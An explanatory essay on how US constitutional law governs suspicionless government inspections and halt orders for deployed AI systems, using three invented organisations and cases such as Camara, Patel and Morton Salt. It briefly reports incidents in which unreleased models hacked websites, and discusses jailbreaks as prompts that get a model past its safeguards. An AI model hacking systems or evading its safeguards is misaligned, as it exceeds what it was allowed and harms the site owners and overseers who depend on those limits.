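# Inspecting and halting deployed AI systems without evidence of wrongdoing: the constitutional law of the United States

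## What it means to inspect or halt an AI system, and which constitutional rules apply

Government inspectors in the United States regularly visit businesses that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Federal officers must inspect underground mines at least four times a year, according to *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, part of Justia's Fourth Amendment commentary, and city officials check ordinary buildings for code violations. These are administrative searches, which check compliance with a regulatory scheme rather than seek evidence of a crime. A regulator might similarly want to audit an AI system already in use, or order its operator to switch it off, without evidence that the developer or operator has broken the law. Whether the Constitution allows the audit depends mostly on Supreme Court decisions about warehouses, mines, junkyards, hotels and motorists at checkpoints, while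 the shutdown order depends mostly on decisions about when the government may act first and hear objections afterwards.

This became a practical problem in 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count Illinois as the third state, after California and New York, to place safety and reporting duties on large AI developers; its governor signed the law on 6 July. Congress has enacted nothing comparable, but three proposals were circulating there at the start of December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

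Governments want to inspect AI companies largely because the companies hold the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. California's law tries to ease this dilemma by letting developers design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to check developers' claims about them. This section covers United States law; the European Union's AI Act rests on a different system of rights.

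### Three invented organisations

The same power affects some organisations very differently from others, so here are three invented examples, none of them under suspicion.

A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has its head office in San Francisco and keeps its models on its own servers in a rented data centre in Texas. Its newest model took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and the company earned $6 billion last year. Both figures are above the thresholds in the three state laws, which, as Levi and colleagues set out, start at 10²⁶ operations and define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adds a minimum computing cost of $100 million, which this model also passed. Tens of millions of people use the model.

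A 400-bed hospital in Illinois uses a diagnostic model that checks head scans for bleeding and moves likely cases to the top of the radiologists' queue. The hospital is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI system in its own work but did not train the model. A vendor in another state trained the model and sends updates twice a year. The software runs on the hospital's computers, which also keep a log of each scan, the model's finding and the radiologist's finding.

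A two-person online shop sells bicycle parts from a spare room in the owner's house. For $40 a month it rents a chatbot that answers questions about delivery and returns. The chatbot's supplier pays for access to the frontier developer's model, so the shop depends on a company it has no contract with.

The state frontier laws apply only to developers. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill at that time, left states free to regulate deployers and users, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A rule covering a hospital or shop that uses an AI system would therefore probably come from a different statute, with different purposes and administered by a different agency.

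### What an inspector might ask for

A regulator that wants to know whether an AI system is safe could ask for roughly seven things, which the three organisations keep in different places.

| | Frontier developer | Hospital | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises | Offices, rented data centre | Wards, server room | A room in the owner's home |
| Staff | Researchers, engineers, security team | Radiologists, IT staff | The owner and one helper |
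| Model weights | Its own servers | A copy on hospital computers | None; the frontier developer has them |
| Training and evaluation records | Its own files | Mostly with the vendor | None |
| Incident logs | Its own files | Record of missed bleeds and faults | A few complaints by email |
| User conversations | Chats of tens of millions of people | None, but patients' scans raise similar concerns | On the supplier's servers |
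| Live test access | An account, or deeper access to internal versions | Test scans on hospital equipment | Anyone can open the website and type |

Inspectors traditionally examine premises and interview staff. Seeing the building probably matters less for AI than for a mine, because looking at servers does not show what the model on them can do. A visit still helps inspectors check physical security, and interviews, in person or by video, can bring out what engineers know but never wrote down.

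Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines them similarly. An inspector can examine weights on the developer's own machines, or take a copy and test it elsewhere. Copying is more worrying for the developer because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The bill lists unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident in its own right.

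A developer can send its training and evaluation records without anyone entering its premises. Training records show how much computing power and what data went into a model, and evaluation records show which tests the developer ran before release and how the model performed. Redaction is usually the hard part. Illinois requires developers to give their auditors unredacted versions of what they publish, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Incident logs often reach the government without an inspection because statutes require companies to report incidents within 72 hours in Illinois and New York and within 15 days in California.

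Unlike the rest, user conversations contain other people's words. The shop's customers type in their addresses, and some of the frontier developer's users type in things they would not tell a friend. A regulator can ask for all the conversations, a random sample, those about one topic, or only statistics that the company computes itself, and these requests vary greatly in how intrusive they are.

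In live test access, the inspector puts questions to the running model and observes its responses. Older inspection law has no close counterpart. When the inspector uses an ordinary customer's account, this is little different from a health official buying a sandwich. That comparison no longer holds when the inspector wants the model without its safeguards, a version that only employees use, or a connection that stays open for months. The SAFE AI Act, one of the December proposals, would go further and embed government evaluators inside AI companies.

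### Learning and stopping

Everything in the table is a way of learning about a system. A halt order is a government order to suspend or restrict the development, release or use of an AI system. An inspection leaves the business running and mainly threatens its privacy and secrets, while a halt can cut off revenue on the day it takes effect and harm people who had no part in the dispute. If the government halted the frontier developer's model, the shop's chatbot would stop working too. If it halted the hospital's model by mistake, a patient with a bleed might wait longer for a radiologist.

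A regulator can halt an AI system by withholding approval before release, suspending a model that customers already use, or forbidding only certain functions or users. A narrow order may have broad effects. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) recounts.

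Inspections and halts can overlap. An evaluator who asks the developer to freeze a model for two weeks, so that the version under test stays the same, has imposed a small halt during an inspection. Inspections also provide grounds for halts. The distinction still determines which constitutional rule matters most, so it is useful to ask what the company loses when the government uses a proposed power.

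Suspecting one firm is different from worrying about a whole class of firms. Suppose an employee tells the Illinois attorney general that the frontier developer falsified its evaluation results. That is a reason to investigate this company, and the ordinary law of investigations can handle it. Now suppose the regulator only believes that any model above 10²⁶ operations might help someone attack a power grid. The worry may be well founded, but it gives no reason to think that this developer has broken a rule. An inspection based only on that worry is a suspicionless inspection, and the recurring constitutional fear is that an official who can freely choose targets will choose them for bad reasons.

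When the government considers halting an AI system, the absence of wrongdoing does not imply the absence of danger. The hospital's model might start to miss bleeds after the hospital installs a new scanner, putting patients at risk even though nobody has broken a rule. The July FRONTIER Act required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for emergency orders, but it did not require a violation. Whether a court would accept such a finding as sufficient depends on how strong the evidence of danger is and how quickly the developer gets a hearing.

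### The constitutional limits

The Fourth Amendment protects people and their "houses, papers, and effects" against "unreasonable searches and seizures", and it sets conditions for warrants. A warrant is a written order in which a judge authorises a search in advance. To get one, an officer must swear to the facts, describe what will be searched, and show probable cause. In a criminal case, probable cause means, roughly, a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in that place. A suspicionless inspection cannot meet this standard, because the inspector by definition has no specific reason to expect such evidence.

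A court decides whether a search is reasonable by weighing how deeply the government intrudes against its need for the search. Much of the argument about inspections concerns whether a reasonable search requires a warrant or whether something else, such as a statute with tight rules, can substitute for one.

For a long time judges doubted that the Fourth Amendment did much to limit inspections. Some early decisions confined it to criminal investigations, and in *Frank v. Maryland* (1959) the Supreme Court upheld a homeowner's conviction for refusing to admit a health inspector who had no warrant. The Court changed course in 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, about a home, and *See v. City of Seattle*, about a commercial warehouse, it held that building inspectors need a warrant if the occupant objects. The Court thought it strange to protect people fully only when they are suspected of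 a crime. That reasoning helps all three organisations, because it means their clean records don't weaken their protection.

The Court then had to explain how an inspector without suspicion could get a warrant, so it gave probable cause a second meaning. To get an inspection warrant, the inspector must show that a neutral general plan selected the business, but not that a violation is likely. When the Court applied this approach to workplace safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), three justices dissented, arguing that it diluted the warrant clause and that courts should instead ask only whether an inspection is reasonable. They had a point, because such a warrant tests little more than how the agency chose its target. But that test may be the protection that matters for a developer that has publicly quarrelled with an administration.

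Courts sometimes allow searches without a warrant. One exception covers closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms sales, where heavy regulation reduces the expectation of privacy. Another covers "special needs", which are government purposes beyond ordinary crime control. These can justify searches without suspicion, such as drug tests for railway employees after accidents.

The due process clauses matter most for halts. The Fifth Amendment binds the federal government and the Fourteenth binds the states, and both forbid taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. Companies count as persons under these clauses. Before the government takes something, due process usually requires notice and a chance to respond before a neutral decision-maker. The Fourteenth Amendment also applies the Fourth Amendment to the states, so state inspectors face the same limits as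 federal ones.

However, due process protects a company only if it has a protected interest to lose. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a system in which developers would need approval before training or releasing a model. They rate the due process risk as negligible but still advise regulators to state what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Their rating fits an unreleased model better than one already in use, whose owner has customers and contracts.

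### Where the power comes from, and how companies challenge it

These doctrines limit what the government may do but give no one the power to act. A federal agency has only the authority that Congress gives it, and a state agency likewise depends on state law, so a legislature must authorise every inspection or halt and the Constitution must permit it. In *Barlow's*, Congress had expressly allowed inspectors to enter workplaces without a warrant, but the Court held the provision unconstitutional. The June export controls instead raised doubts about authorisation. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask, among other things, what legal authority the department had for its order, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

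Mark and Scher conclude that agencies will need new legislation before they can restrict AI models. They rely partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political weight. They allow that agencies might use existing emergency powers in a true emergency. General statutes, such as consumer protection laws, already apply to AI companies, but a regulator that relies on one is bound by its limits. Where no statute applies, a regulator can ask a company to cooperate, but the company can refuse.

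A company can challenge an inspection law as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, the hospital might argue that one particular demand, for a year of identifiable patient scans, was unconstitutional. If it wins, the agency can still enforce the law in other cases. In a facial challenge, the company argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, and a win stops the agency from enforcing it against anyone. The usual test for a facial challenge is hard to meet. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that there are no circumstances in which the law would be valid.

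Taken literally, that test would defeat almost every facial challenge to an inspection law, because some inspections are always lawful, such as those the owner agrees to. Los Angeles made this argument in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), defending an ordinance that let police read hotel guest registers without notice. The Court rejected it because consensual and emergency searches do not depend on the ordinance, and considered only the searches that the ordinance itself authorised. According to Justia, the Court added that facial challenges are unlikely to succeed where a statute leaves substantial ambiguity about what it allows.

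Drafting therefore affects when a law is challenged. A law that states precisely what inspectors may demand invites a lawsuit before the first inspection, and the frontier developer has the money to bring one. A vague law tends to delay the dispute until individual inspections, which each company must challenge on its own. That would be worst for the shop, which could not afford a lawsuit over a $40 chatbot but would be protected at no cost if a richer company won a facial challenge to the same statute.

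## When inspecting an AI system counts as a search

A company that relies on the Fourth Amendment to resist an inspection must first show that the inspection is a search or a seizure, whether the company is challenging a whole statute or a single demand. If the inspection is neither, the amendment does not restrict it, and the regulator needs no warrant, neutral plan or reason for picking that company. Regulators can get some of what they want from an AI company without a search.

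### Two tests

Government officials' conduct is a search if it meets either of two tests. The more familiar one comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public telephone booth and overheard Charles Katz passing on betting information. Although the agents never entered the booth, the Supreme Court found a search because Katz could reasonably assume that nobody else was listening. Courts now use the formula in Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that the person actually expect privacy and that society accept the expectation as reasonable.

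The other test protects property. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers attached a GPS tracker to the underside of a car and followed its movements for 28 days. The majority held that this was a search because the government had physically intruded on private property to obtain information, so it did not need to decide whether a driver can expect privacy on public roads.

Most inspections of AI systems would happen over a network, and the *Jones* majority left cases that involve only electronic signals to the *Katz* test. A monitoring device that an official plugs into the developer's servers resembles the tracker that police attached to the car in *Jones*. If the official instead sends prompts from her own office over a connection that the developer has set up, she has not physically intruded on the developer's property, and the developer must argue that she violated its reasonable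 expectation of privacy. Monitoring software that officials install remotely falls between these two cases, and the Supreme Court has not decided how to treat it.

### Using the product as a customer would

In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a plain-clothes detective browsed in an adult bookshop and bought two magazines, which led to an obscenity prosecution. The Court held that browsing was not a search, because the shop invited the public in, and that the purchase was not a seizure, because the seller willingly handed over the goods. The Court had already allowed a more intrusive visit in *Lewis v. United States* (1966), where a federal narcotics agent lied about who he was, and Lewis invited him home and sold him marijuana. The Court ruled against Lewis because he had turned his home into a place of business and had shown the agent only what he chose to show a buyer.

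An official who opens an ordinary account with the frontier developer and types in questions is in the same position as the detective. She does not have to say that she works for the government, and she can save the answers and repeat the same safety test every week. The same is true of the bicycle shop's chatbot, even though the shop operates from a house, because an official who uses its website never goes near the house.

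The Court warned in *Lewis* that an agent whom the owner invites in for one purpose may not then rummage through the place, so an official who logs in as a customer and exploits a software flaw to read the developer's files has carried out a search. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are harder to classify. Any customer can type one, which favours the regulator. The developer would answer that its terms of service forbid jailbreaks, so its invitation to the public never covered them. It could cite *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), in which the Court held that police who took a drug-sniffing dog on to a porch had gone beyond what a homeowner implicitly allows visitors to do. The regulator probably has the better argument, because the prompt and the reply both travel through a channel that the developer opened to everyone, and the official touches no property.

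The public has no access to the hospital's diagnostic model, so to find out how often it misses a bleed, an official would have to run test scans on the hospital's own equipment.

### Premises, staff and internal versions

In *See v. City of Seattle*, the warehouse case, the Supreme Court distinguished the parts of a business that are open to the public from those that are not. An inspector may walk into the developer's lobby or the hospital's waiting room like anyone else, but entering the laboratories, the server room or the wards without consent is a search. The shop's spare room is inside a home, where the protection is strongest.

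Lawful entry does not cover everything an inspector might do once inside. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police entered a flat after a shooting and moved a turntable slightly to read its serial number, and the Court treated moving it as a separate search. By the same reasoning, permission to check the locks on a server room does not allow an inspector to log in to the servers. Reading or copying the weights on the developer's own machines would very likely be a search under both tests. It is less clear whether copying is also a seizure, because the developer still has the original.

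Interviews raise fewer Fourth Amendment problems for regulators. Asking an engineer questions is not a search if the engineer is free to leave, and in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) the Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect people from confidants who repeat what they hear. If an employee chooses to tell an official about a failed safety test, the developer may have a claim against the employee for breaking a confidentiality agreement, but it has no Fourth Amendment claim against the government.

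Suppose that a regulator orders the developer to give government evaluators a version of the model that has no safeguards and that only forty employees can use. Nobody enters a building, so *Jones* is of little help to the developer. It has a good case under *Katz*, since it restricts access to the model and has obvious commercial reasons for doing so. The regulator could reply that prompts reveal only how a model behaves, not the company's papers. That reply is weak for a model that the public has never used, because the developer has kept that behaviour private.

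### Records and required reports

Incident logs and evaluation results are closer to hotel registers than to the phone call in *Katz*. The ordinance in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment, and to keep the records for 90 days. The trial judge found police inspections of these records constitutional, reasoning that hotels had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. A divided three-judge appeals panel agreed. A larger panel of the same court reversed, holding that the registers are the hotel's private property and that the hotel has a right to keep others from reading them. One dissenter accepted that the inspections were searches and objected only that the majority had ignored how little privacy a hotel has in a list of its guests.

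The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed because hotels had no chance to get a neutral ruling before facing punishment, and it also treated the inspections as searches. Under the property reasoning, the Fourth Amendment applies even if a log's contents are mundane or a statute required the company to keep it. A developer's evaluation records would be protected at least as well as a hotel's guest list, and they reveal far more about the business.

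The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the registers, and the Court left it in place. A legislature can therefore probably require the developer to record its safety tests, and the hospital to record missed bleeds, without a search taking place until an official demands to read the records.

A reporting requirement falls between a requirement to keep records and a requirement to open them to inspectors. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks challenged federal rules that made them keep copies of customers' cheques and report large cash transactions, in most cases those above $10,000. The Court held that keeping the copies was not a search or seizure, since the rules did not themselves give the government access to them. It upheld the reporting rules against the banks' challenge as reasonable, without needing to settle whether a compelled report is a search. It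 noted that the rules clearly described and limited the information required, and that the banks were parties to the transactions they reported.

The incident reports that the three state laws require from developers look much like the bank reports, because the statute fixes the subject in advance and the developer writes about its own system. The comparison weakens as the reporting requirements expand. Two of the justices in the *California Bankers* majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise serious constitutional questions. A duty to send the regulator every log entry as it is written would effectively be an inspection, and a court would probably follow *Patel* instead of *California Bankers*.

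### Weights and logs on another company's computers

The frontier developer's servers are in someone else's data centre, but this changes little because a landlord cannot waive a tenant's rights. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let police into a guest's room, and the Court held that the clerk could not consent for the guest. Likewise, if the data centre's owner unlocks the developer's server cage for an inspector, the inspector has still searched the developer.

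Many AI companies rent their computers, so their files are on machines owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A regulator who asks the cloud provider for those files will rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), because cheques and deposit slips were the bank's own business records and its staff saw them in the ordinary course of work. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records, which the government had used to trace a suspect's movements over 127 days.

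*Carpenter* helps an AI company only partly, since model weights reveal nothing about anyone's daily life. The reasoning in *Miller* helps it more, because a cloud provider does not use its customers' weights in its own business and often cannot read them. As Lu explains in *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own encryption keys, and both sell confidential computing, which hides data from the cloud operator even during processing.

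Lu argues that customers who take these precautions have a reasonable expectation of privacy, as the owner of a locked briefcase does. Courts already accept passwords and encryption as proof that the owner actually expects privacy, so the dispute is over whether that expectation is reasonable. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot make it reasonable, roughly because the Fourth Amendment governs how officials obtain a message, not whether they can understand it. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data. Even if Kerr is right, the developer can argue that taking the encrypted file from the provider was a search.

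Cloud providers also keep records of how many chips a customer used, for how long, and who paid. Lu expects the third-party doctrine to leave customers with little protection for these records. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks, including their names, payment details and internet addresses. President Trump later revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal. Such a rule is close to the one in *California Bankers*, and the cloud provider would be best placed to challenge it.

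### When a private auditor acts for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but a regulator cannot avoid it by leaving inspections to private firms that are really acting for the government. The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some federal rules required railways to test crews after serious accidents, and a railway that obeyed was plainly acting under compulsion. Other rules only allowed railways to test, for instance after a worker broke certain safety rules, and the railways' defenders argued that these tests were private.

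The Court disagreed. The rules overrode conflicting state laws and union contracts, and railways could not bargain away the power to test. The government had a right to receive certain samples and results, and a worker who refused a test had to leave safety-sensitive work. The Court held that this was enough government encouragement, endorsement and participation to bring in the Fourth Amendment, although it upheld the tests under the special needs exception.

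Lu describes several tests that federal appeals courts have developed from this. In the circuits that cover California and Texas, judges ask whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the private party meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits find government action if the private party performed a public function, acted under compulsion, or cooperated with the government.

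Many of the cases concern technology companies that scan users' files for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires the companies to report such images when they find them but not to look for them, and in 2020 the Sixth Circuit held for that reason that Google had scanned files as a private party. In 2021 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose. An AI company could easily meet that standard for any monitoring it already did before a statute was enacted.

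The outside evaluators who began working inside AI companies in late 2026 are a useful test case. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six evaluators have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Their access is similar, but their legal position is different because bank examiners work for the government.

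OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than what Anthropic offered METR, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, its pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any further access, and Transluce takes no payment. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

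The government did encourage all this. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", includes a promise to use outside evaluators and a vague reference to future laws. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its agreements as a way of keeping its promises under the accord, but adds that nobody was forcing the company to do anything.

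Under *Skinner*, these evaluators are probably private actors. Their published terms give the government no right to the findings, and the companies can still refuse access, whereas the railroad employees in *Skinner* could not refuse tests without consequences. The companies also kept much of the control over what is published. METR did its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A threat to punish companies that miss the White House's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors, or an arrangement to pass the evaluators' findings to the Commerce Department, would change the analysis.

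An audit required by statute is different. Suppose a state requires a frontier developer to admit an independent verification organisation, a private body that the state licenses to assess AI developers, and requires that body to send its findings to the attorney general. The developer cannot refuse and the government shares in the results, so *Skinner* applies closely. The auditor may also have commercial motives, but these do not necessarily make it private. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated a nonprofit clearing house for reports of child abuse images as a government entity, largely because Congress had given it special powers and duties.

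Defenders of such a statute would compare it to the rules on financial audits. Securities law has long required public companies to hire private accountants, who are not ordinarily thought of as government searchers. The analogy is strongest where the developer picks its own auditor and the government sees only a signed opinion, and weakest where the state selects the auditor, decides what to examine and collects the raw evidence. Legislators who want to keep the statute close to the accounting model should therefore limit what the state receives. Those who want the state to have the evidence should give the developer the same safeguards as in an official inspection.

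If the auditor is truly private, officials may look at whatever it passes to them, provided they learn no more than it had already discovered. Appeals courts disagree about how strict this limit is when software has flagged a file that no person has opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have required a warrant in such cases, while the Fifth and Sixth have not. This disagreement would affect an auditor that automatically scans a million logs and forwards the suspicious ones.

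### Who can object

Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so people can challenge only searches that violate their own rights. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), police found a rifle under a car seat, and the passengers could not challenge the search because they claimed neither the car nor the rifle. Several parties often hold an AI system at the same time, so a regulator's choice of which one to ask for evidence also affects who can object.

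If a hospital has a copy of its vendor's diagnostic model and lets an inspector examine it, the vendor will struggle to challenge the inspection, because it took that risk when it handed the model over. The Supreme Court used this reasoning in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969) to reject a challenge by a man whose cousin had let police search a duffel bag the two shared. A vendor has a stronger claim if it encrypts the weights so that the hospital can run the model but not read it, because the vendor has then kept more control.

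The bicycle shop is in the weakest position. Its chatbot's conversations are stored on the supplier's servers, and the frontier developer may have copies. If a regulator demands the logs from the supplier, the supplier can object as a hotel could, but the shop probably cannot and may never learn of the demand. Customers whose words are in the logs may have their own claims.

Cloud providers have some incentive to resist informal government requests. Amazon's policy is to disclose customer content only when the law requires it, and Microsoft answers only valid legal process, according to Lu, so an informal request to either is unlikely to succeed.

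### Types of access compared

The table assumes that the company has not agreed to the access, except where it says so.

| Type of access | Is it a search? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Typing into a public chatbot | No search | Any customer can do the same (*Macon*, *Lewis*) |
| Jailbreaking a public chatbot | Unsettled, probably no search | The channel is public, but the terms of service may forbid it |
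| Interviewing staff who are willing to talk | No search | Companies bear the risk that employees talk (*Hoffa*) |
| Entering offices, server rooms or wards | Search | These areas are not open to the public (*See*) |
| Testing an internal version of a model | Unsettled, probably a search | The developer keeps its behaviour private (*Katz*) |
| Copying weights from the developer's machines | Search | Officials intrude on property and on secrets |
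| Requiring a company to keep logs | No search | The government sees nothing yet (*California Bankers*) |
| Requiring reports on fixed subjects | Unsettled, but lawful if narrow | The Court upheld bank reports as reasonable |
| Reading a company's logs on demand | Search | The records are the company's own property (*Patel*) |
| Getting usage records from a cloud provider | Search of the provider, probably not of the customer | The provider made the records for its own business (*Miller*) |
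| Getting encrypted weights from a cloud provider | Unsettled | The provider holds the files but cannot read them |
| Evaluation by an auditor whom the company invited | No search | The auditor is private and the company agreed |
| Audit required by statute, with findings sent to the state | Unsettled, probably a search | The state compels the audit and shares the results (*Skinner*) |

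## Inspecting by agreement, subpoena or inspection warrant

An official who wants more than a customer's view of an AI system usually has to conduct a search, and courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable unless an exception applies. A regulator can often avoid arguing about exceptions by asking the company for permission, sending it a subpoena, or asking a judge for an inspection warrant. A sensible regulator would try them in that order, because each uses up more time and goodwill than the one before. None of them requires suspicion that the company has broken a rule.

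### Asking the company to agree

A company that agrees to a search gives up its Fourth Amendment objection to it. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973) the Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary, but that officials need not tell people they may refuse. Judges decide whether consent was voluntary from all the circumstances. Consent covers only what a reasonable person would have understood the parties to mean. A hospital that lets an inspector run test scans has not agreed to let her read patients' files. It can also withdraw its consent during the visit, but not for what she has already seen.

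An agreement can give officials internal versions of a model, or a connection that stays open for months, which they may not get any other way. Reaching one can also take only days. The federal government already relies on agreement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

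A company can refuse consent, or agree to everything except the most important test. Consent can also be invalid. In *Bumper v. North Carolina* (1968), officers told a woman that they had a warrant, and she let them in. The Court held that she had only submitted to a claim of authority. If an official wrongly tells the bicycle shop's owner that the law requires the shop to hand over its emails, the owner's cooperation is not consent. The official must also reasonably believe that the person agreeing has authority to do so. A night-shift radiographer can probably agree to show an inspector the scanner, but not to open the hospital's server logs.

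### Making consent a condition of a licence or contract

A legislature might try to get consent in advance by refusing a licence to any developer that will not accept inspections. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits this. Roughly, if the government could not directly require someone to give up a constitutional right, it may not make a benefit depend on giving up that right unless the condition is closely enough connected to the benefit. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), the Supreme Court reasoned that a state able to force the surrender of one right in this way could force the surrender of them all.

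The cases on inspections are mixed. In *See*, the Court said it was not questioning licensing programmes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale, and it left challenges to them for individual cases. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), it let New York stop welfare payments to a mother who refused a caseworker's home visit. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), it expected licence conditions that require access for reasonable health and safety inspections to pass its test easily. That case concerned the taking of property rather than searches, so it helps regulators only by analogy.

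On the other side, New York's highest court held in *Sokolov v. Village of Freeport* (1981) that a village could not require landlords to accept warrantless inspections to get rental permits. In 2014 the Eleventh Circuit rejected Florida's argument that welfare applicants had consented to drug tests by signing a form required to receive benefits.

Inspection terms are easier to defend in a contract than in a licence. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts, and the Court held him to that agreement. The Court later vacated the judgment, but judges still cite its reasoning. The invented hospital has probably agreed to something similar, because hospitals that treat Medicare patients accept inspections, many of them unannounced, and the federal government can exclude a hospital from Medicare if it refuses inspectors immediate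 access. A government department that buys the frontier developer's model could likewise write testing rights into the contract.

A licence that every developer needs before it may release a model looks less like a bargain. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government grants in exchange for something, and a developer would argue the same about selling software. Such a licence would probably be safer if it required the holder to admit inspectors who follow a neutral plan, after the holder has had a chance to object. The condition would then speed up inspections that would be constitutional anyway, and a court would have less reason to ask whether the consent was real.

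Illinois has enacted something close to a licence but without the inspection condition. From January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact people. After notice and a hearing, the state can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing. The invented developer would owe $365,000 for a full year, or about 0.006% of its revenue.

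### Demanding records by subpoena

When a company refuses, or agrees too slowly, the regulator can send a subpoena, which is an order to hand over documents, answer questions or testify. Many agencies can issue one without going to a judge first.

The constitutional test for an agency's demand for information comes from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, had ordered a group of salt producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices. It later demanded detailed reports on how they were complying, and Morton Salt objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Supreme Court allowed the demand, explaining that an agency may investigate because it suspects a violation or simply because it wants assurance that there is none. The demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's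 authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

The standard for an agency subpoena is much lower than probable cause, for two main reasons. First, the Court compared an agency to a grand jury, which may ask questions to find out whether there is anything to prosecute. Second, a subpoena intrudes less than a search, because nobody enters the building, the company's own staff collect the files, and the company can take its objections to a judge before handing anything over.

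On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are a type of subpoena, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Curi also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

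The FTC did have grounds for suspicion, because the companies had disclosed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites, and an agency could reasonably ask whether their marketing had misled customers about safety. Under *Morton Salt*, it could have sent much the same demands without any incident. The part of the test that limits the FTC most is the requirement that an inquiry fall within the agency's authority. The FTC can ask what a company told the public about its safeguards, because false claims might deceive consumers. It would find it harder to justify a demand for everything the company knows about biological weapons, since that risk is less closely connected to unfair or deceptive business practices.

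Section 6(b) of the FTC Act is an even plainer example of a demand without suspicion. It lets the agency order companies to file reports for a general study. In September 2025 the FTC used it to ask seven companies how their chatbots affect children, how the companies enforce their own age limits, and what they do with the personal information people type in.

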